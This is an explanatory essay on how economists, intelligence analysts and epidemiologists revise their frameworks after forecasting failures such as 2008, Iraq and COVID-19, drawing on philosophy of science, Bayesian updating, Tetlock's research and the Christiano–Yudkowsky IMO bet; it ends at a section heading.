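# How expert communities revise their frameworks after a major forecasting failure

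## What was forecast, what happened, and the terms used here

Governments, banks and hospitals plan around forecasts from expert communities, such as economists who project growth, intelligence analysts who estimate what a hostile state is doing, and epidemiologists who model outbreaks. Members of each community use much the same data, models and habits, so they tend to be wrong together. A forecasting failure is a large gap between what a community expected and what happened. After a bad failure, the members have to work out the cause. They may have been unlucky, put a wrong number into a sound model, or followed a poor procedure. Their whole way of looking at the subject may instead be at fault, which is the hardest explanation to accept.

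US intelligence agencies faced that choice after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the search for Iraqi weapons. Macroeconomists faced it after the financial crisis of 2008, and epidemiologists after COVID-19.

### Growth in 2009

In April 2008, with a US housing slump already spreading into the banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2008) expected the world economy to grow by around 3.8% in 2009. On 8 October, three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the IMF (2008) cut that forecast to 3.0%, with 0.5% for the advanced economies. World output instead fell by 0.8% in 2009, and output in the advanced economies fell by 3.2%, according to the IMF's *A Policy-Driven, Multispeed Recovery* (2010). Statisticians revise such figures for years, and Bloomberg Law's *IMF Sees Great Lockdown Recession as Worst Since Depression* (2020) gives the 2009 fall in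 world output as only 0.1%. By that later figure, the April forecast was still 3.9 percentage points too high.

Forecasters elsewhere did no better. In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, Potter (2011) reviewed his colleagues' forecasts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Their April 2008 forecast of US unemployment at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people. Based on past errors, 70% of such forecasts should have been within 0.7 percentage points of the actual rate. Potter mostly blamed complacency after two calm decades. Ahir and Loungani (2014) found that private forecasters had predicted none of the 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before each one.

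### Warnings in 2001, an estimate in 2002

In the intelligence case, the president's daily intelligence brief carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September 2001, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The warnings came closest to a number in May, when the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the national security adviser that the threat was 7 on a scale of 10, compared with 8 during the millennium alert. In late June, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that a major attack was likely in July, but none came that month. On 11 September, al Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

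Thirteen months later the same agencies made the opposite error. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), the summary of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, says that Saddam Hussein had probably stocked at least 100 metric tons of chemical weapons agents and possibly as much as 500. The agencies conceded in the same sentence that they had little specific information on the stockpile. A defender of the estimate, quoted by ProCon, confirms that they still had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country, found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. The WMD Commission's *Overview of the Report*, from the official inquiry into the failure, attributes the error in large part to analysts who were "too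 wedded to their assumptions" about Saddam's intentions.

### COVID-19 deaths in 2020

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London under Neil Ferguson published the best-known projections of the Covid-19 pandemic. The team projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. Neither condition held, and the United States had counted about 350,000 deaths by the end of the year.

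A few weeks after the Imperial report, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, forecast about 60,000 US deaths by 4 August. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April and was above 150,000 on 4 August. Other groups' models gave quite different numbers for the same weeks, and researchers later scored dozens of models against what happened.

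### What kind of failure each one was

Most of the 62 recessions were missed events, meaning that forecasters expected output to rise and it fell. But in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and found that forecasters generally knew a recession year would be different from others. They missed its size by a wide margin until the year was almost over. The IMF made a similar error in April 2008, when it expected a "mild recession" in the United States that year and growth of 0.6% the next (Lall, 2008, *IMF Predicts Slower World Growth Amid Serious Market Crisis*). The US economy shrank by 2.5% in 2009. So 2008 counts as a missed event or as a wrong size, depending on whether one asks if output would fall or by how much. British economists covered both in a letter answering Queen Elizabeth II's question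 about the crisis, in which they admitted a failure to foresee its "timing, extent and severity" (quoted in Levy, Mayer and Raviv, 2022, *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*).

IHME's error was one of size and date together: deaths reached the August total in April.

The warning about Iraq was a false alarm, and economists have raised false alarms too, on a smaller scale. By September 2009, when the severity of the slump was clear, forecasters predicted recessions in eight countries for the following year. Ahir and Loungani found that only three of those recessions occurred.

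The summer of 2001 fits none of these descriptions well. Analysts expected something terrible to happen and it did, so it is hard to call the event missed. But their reports held few specifics on time, place, method or target, and most pointed overseas. Officials acted on the specifics they had by closing the embassy in Yemen, moving the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and launching operations involving 20 countries against al Qaeda cells. They did very little at home. In July the FBI told police forces and other agencies that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack inside the United States, though it would not rule one out. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the domestic agencies "never mobilized". A general warning can thus be right but too vague to use. Those who wrote it will feel vindicated by the event, even though their readers could not have used the warning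 to prevent it.

That is also different from a correct forecast that people had and set aside. The Iraq estimate contains something close to one. Most agencies took Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as compelling evidence of a programme to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in the same document. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets and found no compelling case for a coherent nuclear weapons programme. It still thought Baghdad was making at least a limited effort to keep up nuclear-related capabilities, so its dissent was closer to the truth but not entirely right. In economics, Potter says that Nouriel Roubini and other analysts who distrusted the long period of calm judged the risk of bad outcomes much better than the bank's staff did.

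When a sound dissent exists, someone in the community has the knowledge it needs, and the community has weighed it badly. New data or a better model may not fix that. But if there are many dissenters, one of them will always turn out to have been right, so a single success does not show that the rest of the community should have listened to that person.

### Forecasts and projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a projection is a claim about what would happen under stated conditions. If those conditions are not met, the outcome does not directly test the projection. The 2.2 million American deaths in the Imperial report were a projection, and comparing them with the 350,000 recorded by the end of 2020 shows very little about whether the model was good. A fair test would compare the model's figures for the policies governments adopted with the deaths that followed.

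Forecasters can also use a projection's conditions to excuse a miss. IHME's figure assumed that social distancing would last through May, and several states lifted restrictions sooner. The early lifting cannot explain the miss, because deaths passed 60,000 in April, and most people who died that month had caught the virus while restrictions were in force. The IMF also calls its numbers projections. Those of October 2008 assumed that real exchange rates would stay at their levels from 18 August to 15 September, the day Lehman failed, but exchange rates do not plausibly explain the 3.8-point shortfall in world growth.

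The Iraq estimate contains both conditional and unconditional claims. It stated that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade "if left unchecked". The United States invaded in March 2003, so that forecast was never tested. The claims that Iraq already had chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme were unconditional, and they were wrong.

### Frameworks and assumptions

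A community's framework is the set of shared assumptions, models and working methods it uses to make its forecasts. A core assumption is one the community would give up last, because most of its other work depends on it. An auxiliary assumption is a belief about data, inputs or conditions that forecasters need to derive a forecast from the core assumptions.

The core belief of the analysts working on Iraq was that Saddam had kept his weapons programmes and was hiding them. The claim that the tubes were for centrifuges was auxiliary, because an analyst could have dropped it and kept the rest. At the New York Fed, the staff's finding that American houses were not clearly overpriced was auxiliary, while the belief that financial markets are broadly efficient was much closer to the core. The core of an epidemic model is the idea that infections grow with contact between infected and susceptible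 people, and the share of infected people who die is an input.

Every forecast depends on both core and auxiliary assumptions, so a failed forecast shows that at least one of these was false, but not which. Experts who want to keep the core can nearly always blame an auxiliary assumption, and quite often they are right to.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and the result holds only for conditions like those in which she made them. The New York Fed based its 70% error bands mostly on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, an unusually steady period, and the bands gave a poor idea of what could happen outside it.

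The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from outcomes. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result; then average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
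|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that does not happen scores 0.81, more than twice the 0.36 of one who gave it 60%. Squaring also encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score from stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero only when she states the true chance.

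Lall reported that the IMF's April 2008 outlook gave a 25% chance that world growth would be 3% or less in 2008 and 2009, which the fund treated as equivalent to a global recession. The IMF's January 2010 estimates put growth at 3.0% in 2008 and −0.8% in 2009, so the event happened and the forecast scores 0.56. That is a poor score, but a quarter of events given a 25% chance should happen, so a single case cannot show whether the forecast was bad or unlucky.

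The Iraq estimate cannot be scored because "high confidence" is not a number. If a reader takes it to mean 90%, the judgment on chemical weapons scores 0.81; if 60%, it scores 0.36. The analysts can say afterwards that they meant either. Potter recalls in *Models only get you so far* that, after the Iraq controversy, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament to make such judgments more accurate and precise. He compares the analysts' failure with that of economists in 2008, which he calls "similarly humbling".

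Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It is easy to read the warnings of 2001 this way. On 29 May, Clarke warned about a different al Qaeda figure, Abu Zubaydah, whose probable targets were Israeli. He wrote that attacks were likely and that officials would wonder afterwards what more they could have done to stop them, which can now look like a prediction of the September attacks. The 6 August brief, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", was the 36th item that year related to bin Laden or al Qaeda and the first about an attack inside the country. Even the 9/11 Commission could not say for certain whether the summer's threat reports were connected to the September plot. Hindsight makes a failed framework seem less reasonable than it was and its critics seem wiser, and the best protection is a dated record of what people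 expected at the time.

### Four kinds of repair

Once a community accepts that a forecasting failure was not just bad luck, it can revise its framework in several ways. After 2008, macroeconomists mostly added parts to their models, especially banks and credit. US intelligence agencies changed their rules for analysis, including how analysts describe their sources and state their confidence. Epidemic forecasters combined rival models into a single forecast, called an ensemble, and scored it alongside the individual models. Replacing a core assumption is rarer and slower. It happened during the pandemic in the study of how respiratory viruses spread, where health authorities had long held that most such viruses travel in large droplets over short distances.

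AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers in this field have also seen forecasts fail in both directions, about how fast AI would improve and about how it would misbehave. They too have to decide which failures came from bad luck or a bad input, and which should lead them to give up a core assumption.

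## How much a failed forecast should count against a framework

Philosophers of science have long argued about how to find the false assumption behind a failed prediction and how much to lower confidence in the other assumptions. Most of their cases come from astronomy and physics, where the outcomes are now known.

### The Duhem–Quine problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on beliefs about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the predicted result does not appear, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or one of these other beliefs is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Duhem's main example, Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. If light were a stream of particles, as Newton thought, it should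 travel faster in water than in air. Foucault found the opposite. Duhem thought it rash to reject the particle theory because of this result, since the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and physicists who cared enough could have changed those assumptions.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. People can keep any belief in the web if they change enough of the others. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can decide that this is a different street, or even that they are hallucinating. Quine thought people change as little as they can and start with the beliefs that matter least to the rest. Experts do the same when they give up an auxiliary assumption to keep the core of their framework.

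Keeping a theory and revising another assumption worked for astronomers with Uranus but failed with Mercury. When Uranus did not follow the orbit calculated from Newton's laws, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also departed from its calculated orbit, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's laws, explained Mercury's orbit. The two proposals were about equally sensible before anyone had looked for the planets through a telescope.

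When a forecast fails, forecasters usually know more than that something was wrong. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger 2020) distinguishes a logical form of the problem, in which nothing favours one assumption over another, from an epistemic form, in which some assumptions have better support. Scientists routinely solve the epistemic form. An epidemiologist who has just measured a disease's death rate in several countries, for example, has good reason to look for the error in other assumptions.

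### Anomalies and repairs

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that most scientists work inside a paradigm, which is roughly a framework in the sense used here. They treat a result that does not fit, which he called an anomaly, as a puzzle. If nobody solves it, "only the practitioner is blamed, not his tools". Every paradigm has anomalies, and scientists solve most of them or put them aside. A crisis begins when the best scientists in a field try for a long time to resolve an important anomaly and fail. Members of the field then lose confidence in the paradigm, argue about fundamentals and try alternatives, but Kuhn thought they do not abandon it until they have another to replace it.

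Kuhn did not say how many anomalies amount to a crisis. He was also mainly describing what scientists do, so a community whose forecast has just failed cannot learn from him whether it should be in crisis.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a "hard core" of central assumptions and a "protective belt" of auxiliary ones. He allowed scientists to protect the core as long as their repairs were progressive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a repair is progressive if the new version of the theory predicts something that neither the old version nor its rivals predicted, and if some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it only absorbs the failure, or if its new predictions also fail. By this test, proposing Neptune was a progressive repair, but proposing Vulcan was not. Lakatos's favourite example of a degenerating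 programme was Marxism, whose supporters explained rising wages (with a theory of imperialism) and the revolts in Berlin, Budapest and Prague only after the event.

Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his co-author, Elie Zahar, that a known fact can count as a new prediction if nobody designed the theory's core to explain it. Mercury's orbit therefore counts in Einstein's favour, although astronomers had known about it for decades. This condition is hard for forecasters to meet because they have plenty of old data to fit. A macroeconomic model rebuilt after 2008 to reproduce the crisis gets no credit for doing so.

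The main objection to Lakatos is that the verdict comes too late. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, but the evidence it needs may take a very long time to arrive. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift against the farther ones during the year, and astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published. Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma. If scientists abandon every degenerating programme, they will lose some that would have recovered, but if they may carry on regardless, the test hardly differs from "anything goes". Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, and that those who persist with a degenerating one need only admit how badly it is doing.

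In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the environmental explanation of IQ differences between groups was a degenerating programme compared with the hereditary one. That judgement became embarrassing in 1987, when James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Lakatos also conceded, as Mayo (1996) notes in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, that people can defend any hard core "progressively".

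A central bank that has just failed to forecast a recession still has to set interest rates next month. Under Lakatos's test, its economists can demand a new, dated forecast from anyone who proposes a repair to their framework, but the test doesn't measure how much they should trust the old framework in the meantime.

### Calculating the blame

People can use probability theory to work out how much a failed forecast should count against a framework, provided that they know how confident they were beforehand. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible explanation by the probability of the outcome if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science in Amsterdam, applied the rule in 1979 to Duhem's problem, which is how to decide which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. He extended the analysis in *Further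 Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982).

A hypothetical forecaster in early 2008 expects a mild year. Her core assumption, which she gives a probability of 0.8, is that banks can absorb losses without cutting off credit. Her auxiliary assumption, which she gives 0.6, is that the losses banks have reported are roughly correct. She treats the two as independent. A deep recession follows, to which she had given a probability of 0.05 if both assumptions were true and 0.5 otherwise.

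| Core | Auxiliary | Probability before | Probability of recession | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.08 |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.56 |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.14 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.284, gives the last column. The core is true in the first two rows, so its probability is now (0.024 + 0.160) / 0.284, or about 0.65. The auxiliary is true in the first and third rows, so its probability is now (0.024 + 0.060) / 0.284, or about 0.30.

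The most likely explanation, with probability 0.56, is that only the auxiliary assumption was false, so she is right to start by checking the banks' accounts. But the probability that her core assumption is false has risen from 0.20 to 0.35, and she would be wrong to remain as confident in it as before.

The pattern is easier to see using odds, which are the probability that an assumption is true divided by the probability that it is false. The core starts with odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these numbers, the failure multiplies the odds on each assumption by 1 − 0.9 × (the probability of the other one). The core's odds become 4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 1.84, which is a probability of 0.65, as before. The core's probability falls further if she was more confident in the auxiliary.

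Changing the inputs one at a time shows what matters most:

| Case | Core | Auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.30 |
| Rivals to the core did no better (recession at 0.05 whenever the auxiliary is true) | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.13 |
| A rival expected the recession (0.9 if only the core is false) | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.60 → 0.40 |
| She had checked the auxiliary carefully | 0.80 → 0.37 | 0.95 → 0.84 |
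| She had checked it, and a rival expected the recession | 0.80 → 0.25 | 0.95 → 0.89 |

A failed forecast should lower confidence in a framework's core claims most when the auxiliary assumptions behind the forecast are well supported and someone working from different core claims predicted the result. If the result was just as surprising under every alternative to those claims, confidence in them need not fall at all.

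Dorling's historical case is close to that last situation. Astronomers had found that the moon was slowly speeding up, and they celebrated when Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to derive the effect from Newton's theory. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant that the observation contradicted the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up an auxiliary assumption, that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling showed that this response need not be favouritism towards Newton's theory. He gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and he estimated that only about 2% of the probability on rival theories belonged to ones that implied such an effect. The observation then lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.897 and that of the auxiliary to 0.003. Even if the auxiliary starts at 0.99, it falls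 to about 0.17, while Newton's theory falls only to 0.75.

He thought the social sciences are usually different, because a plausible rival theory that predicts the embarrassing result is easy to find. Marx expected workers' living standards to decline under capitalism, while nearly every other theory predicted a rise. Economists and intelligence analysts mostly face such rivals too. Some analysts had distrusted the long calm before the 2008 financial crisis, and the State Department's intelligence bureau had doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A community with such rivals has less excuse than the astronomers had for blaming a failure entirely on an auxiliary assumption.

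An obvious objection is that the result depends on the numbers chosen, so anyone who wants a particular answer can look for numbers that produce it. Dorling admitted that he was guessing what nineteenth-century astronomers would have bet, but he relied on the result staying much the same across a wide range of guesses, and in the moon's case it does. Mayo called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem", a label that Hartmann (2024) finds somewhat pejorative, although he too doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by it as history.

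In forecasting it often will not. If the invented forecaster had given her auxiliary assumption a probability of 0.95, the probability she gives her core should drop to 0.37. If she decides after the recession that she had given the auxiliary only 0.3, the core's probability drops only to 0.74. Her memory of which figure she used is unreliable, so the calculation is much more useful when she has written the numbers down in advance.

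### Several misses with one cause

Private forecasters failed to foresee 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009. These failures are much closer to one piece of evidence against their framework than to 62, because the financial crisis was a large common cause of the recessions and the forecasts shared many assumptions.

With the invented numbers, if three forecasts fail and each relied on a separate auxiliary with a probability of 0.6, the core's odds are multiplied by 0.46 each time and its probability falls from 0.80 to 0.28. If all three relied on the same auxiliary, that auxiliary being false would explain every failure, so the core's probability would fall only to 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 that follows a single failure. It would still be 0.62 after 62 failures.

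Correct forecasts should be counted the same way. An analyst who correctly forecasts recessions in six countries from one hunch about American house prices should get credit for about one success. Before counting hits or misses, one has to check whether a single lucky or mistaken input would have produced them all. The forecasters surprised by AI progress in November 2026 also need to make this check.

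### Improbable compared with what

How much a failed forecast should count against a framework depends on how probable the outcome was under that framework compared with a rival. A low probability alone means little, because unlikely things happen all the time. Dividing the rival's probability by the framework's gives the likelihood ratio. For example, if the framework gave the outcome a 5% chance and the rival gave it 50%, the ratio is 10 to 1 in the rival's favour. If the rival gave it only 4%, the outcome slightly favours the original framework.

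A failed prediction can even strengthen a theory. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, a test of the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The expected effect appeared, but when other physicists repeated the experiment, they found that its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support, since without such currents there was little reason to expect any effect. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor. Forecasters who get the event right and the date wrong can sometimes make the same argument. Richard Clarke's warning of a major attack in July 2001 is arguably an example, because the September attacks would have surprised anyone who thought al Qaeda was a minor threat even more than they surprised him.

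Computing a likelihood ratio requires both sides to have assigned a probability to the same event beforehand. After 2008 and after Iraq, hardly anyone could produce both probabilities.

### The Olympiad bet

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, thought abrupt jumps were more likely. They looked for a question on which they would make different forecasts and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold.

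Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky. Christiano estimated a less than 8% chance that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would reach gold within the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky estimated more than 16%. Christiano also estimated a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, defined in most years as problem 6. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

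If Christiano's figure is taken as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, a gold medal has a likelihood ratio of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit, where a bit is a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. That result would have counted for less because both men thought gold unlikely. Someone who had trusted the two equally should move to 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky after a gold, or 67%. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's view only 20% should move to 33% and still think Christiano more likely to be right. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to state a higher figure if he wanted more credit for winning. At 30%, the ratio would have been nearly 4.

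In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators graded Google's answers and that the model kept to the time limit. In 2024 Google's systems had needed two to three days of computation to reach a silver-medal score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers and said, in the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), that the model had no tools or internet access.

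Before that year's contest, Christiano had posted his conditions for conceding on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wanted enough complete solutions for gold without partial credit, one final proof per problem, four and a half hours for each day's problems, and a system that nobody adjusted after seeing the questions. The results met the first condition. For the others, outsiders depended largely on what the companies told them, since the organisers had checked Google's answers but not its system or procedures. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), warned that extra time, or choosing among many attempts, can turn a contestant who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist. Christiano had said he would give the companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within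 a week of the contest, and he conceded. Neither model solved problem 6, so the results did not meet the condition about the hardest problem.

It is less clear than the arithmetic suggests how far this should change anyone's view of AI in general. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that neither man had thought about the question very carefully. He still expected a gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which would double the odds.

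The result also depended partly on luck in the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and found only one other year since 2000 in which at least five of the six problems were so easy. AI systems could already solve problems of that level. The sixth was a very hard combinatorics problem, and Christiano had said that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems of that kind. The contest did not contradict that belief, even though his forecast was wrong.

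But he could not use the easy exam to take back the whole bit of evidence he had conceded, because his 8% already allowed for some years' problems suiting a machine. The right comparison would be between the probabilities each man gave to a gold medal if the exam was easy, and neither had written one down.

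## How experts defend a framework after a failed forecast

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent about twenty years collecting the kind of record that Christiano and Yudkowsky lacked. He asked specialists in politics and economics to write down probabilities for future events and the reasoning behind them. Once the outcomes were known, he asked them what they now believed. This let him measure how much they changed their views after a failed forecast, and he kept a list of the reasons they gave for not changing them.

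### How far the experts moved

Tetlock published early results in a 1999 paper, which he later turned into a book chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002). The experts he studied forecast outcomes such as whether the Communist Party would keep power in the Soviet Union, whether white-minority rule would last in South Africa and whether Quebec would leave Canada. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers some 280 experts and 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. For most questions, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election.

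For some of the forecasts, Tetlock also asked the experts how confident they were in their understanding of the situation, how likely the outcome was if they were right about it, and how likely it was if they were wrong. He could then use Bayes's rule to calculate, from an expert's own answers, how much confidence she should lose if her forecast failed.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view of Soviet politics. She thinks the Communist Party has a 20% chance of falling if her view is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. If the party falls, the odds that her view is right should drop from 4:1 to 1:1, because the fall was four times as likely if she was wrong. Her confidence should therefore drop to 50%.

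Few of the experts revised their beliefs as far as Bayes's rule required. Tetlock placed them on a scale between two types, which he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many small ones and distrust grand theories. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, reports that when their forecasts were wrong, hedgehogs moved 19% of the required distance and foxes moved 59%. When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs moved 80% and foxes 60%.

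Applying those averages to the invented expert shows how her confidence would change over time. In each case, she starts with a confidence of 0.80, and a success is as informative as a failure.

| What happens | Bayes's rule | Hedgehog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| One success | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| A failure, then a success | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| The same again | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

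After two failures and two successes, the evidence cancels out, so an expert should be as confident as she was at the start. A hedgehog would instead be 93% sure of a view that has been wrong half the time. Real experts will not have followed this path exactly, but it shows why the gap between 19% and 80% distorts their confidence more than slow updating alone. Foxes also updated too little, but by about the same proportion in both directions, so they stay fairly close to the right level of confidence.

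Some of the hedgehogs became more confident after a failure, when they should have become less confident. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts nearly always calculated the odds as if their own view were correct. Few spontaneously considered how likely the event was under anyone else's view, so they left out half of the likelihood ratio. This habit may explain part of the resistance. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so they would not correct errors they didn't remember making.

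Collins points out that the experts were filling in a survey with little at stake, and probably answered many questions without much thought. An expert who wrote 0.2 without thinking may reasonably decline to base her beliefs on that number years later. But carelessness alone should not make people take their successes so much more seriously than their failures. The experts also had little to lose by admitting a mistake to a researcher, whereas an economist or intelligence chief who has advised a government in public has a reputation to protect.

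### Seven defences

Tetlock recorded seven kinds of excuse for failed forecasts, which he called belief-system defences. Experts who relied on one big idea (hedgehogs) used them more than those who drew on many (foxes). A forecaster can use any of these defences honestly if her original forecast included the relevant qualification.

| Defence | Example | What the forecaster needed to say beforehand |
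|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | Rapid market reform would have made Russia prosper in the 1990s, but the government never carried it out | Which reforms she meant, and how to tell whether they had happened |
| An outside shock intervened | The economy would have grown in 2020 without the pandemic | That the forecast assumed no such shock |
| It almost happened | The hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly saved Communist rule in the Soviet Union | A probability, and what would count as close |
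| Only the timing was off | Quebec has not left Canada yet, but it will | A deadline |
| Nobody can predict such things | The Soviet collapse was beyond anyone's foresight | Probabilities close to the historical average |
| It was the right mistake to make | Overrating Soviet strength was safer than underrating it | How much worse one error would be than the other |
| It was bad luck | The forecaster gave the event 20%, and it happened | The 20%, with enough other forecasts to check her calibration |

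Vague language makes these defences available to almost everyone. Many forecasts hold only if other things stay equal, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper by Tetlock and colleagues, notes that other things never stay equal outside a laboratory. Someone who says that Quebec might secede if tensions continue, for example, cannot be wrong. She could make clear what would count against her by instead giving a 40% chance of secession by the end of 2000 if the separatists hold a referendum.

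Near misses carry some information. In the Quebec referendum of October 1995, 49.4% of voters chose sovereignty, so a forecaster who had given secession a 40% chance should be rated above one who had given it 1%. By the same reasoning, forecasters who said Canada would hold together were only narrowly right. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts often claimed near misses of their own, but almost none of them excused a rival on the same grounds. Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for near misses when he scored the forecasts. Hedgehogs gained more than foxes because they had missed more often, but they caught up only if he made the credit implausibly large.

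The "right mistake" defence rests on confusing a probability with a decision. If missing a real weapons programme would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a government should act whenever the probability is above 10%, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. Most of its alarms could then be false without anyone having made an error. The analysts should still report 10% and let the government weigh the harms. The 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed high confidence that the weapons existed, so analysts cannot defend that judgment by saying that it was better to be safe.

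Experts can reasonably blame a failed forecast on an outside shock only if the shock came from outside their subject. Few people would fault an economist's model for leaving out a new coronavirus. The bank failures of 2008 are a weaker excuse, because a framework for forecasting the economy arguably ought to cover banks.

Experts who excuse a failed forecast by saying that events are unpredictable also imply, perhaps without meaning to, that their earlier successes were luck. Some of Tetlock's forecasters started out confident and ended up sounding like people who doubt that anyone can forecast politics at all.

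Requiring forecasters to state every assumption beforehand would be too strict, because nobody can list them all. The astronomers who blamed tidal friction for the moon's odd motion were right to suspect it, even though they had not said in advance that tides might matter. A defence that appears only after the failure may still be true, but it needs independent evidence, which astronomers had once they saw Neptune through a telescope. Until that evidence arrives, experts should lose as much confidence in the framework as the original numbers imply.

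### The cult that expected a flood

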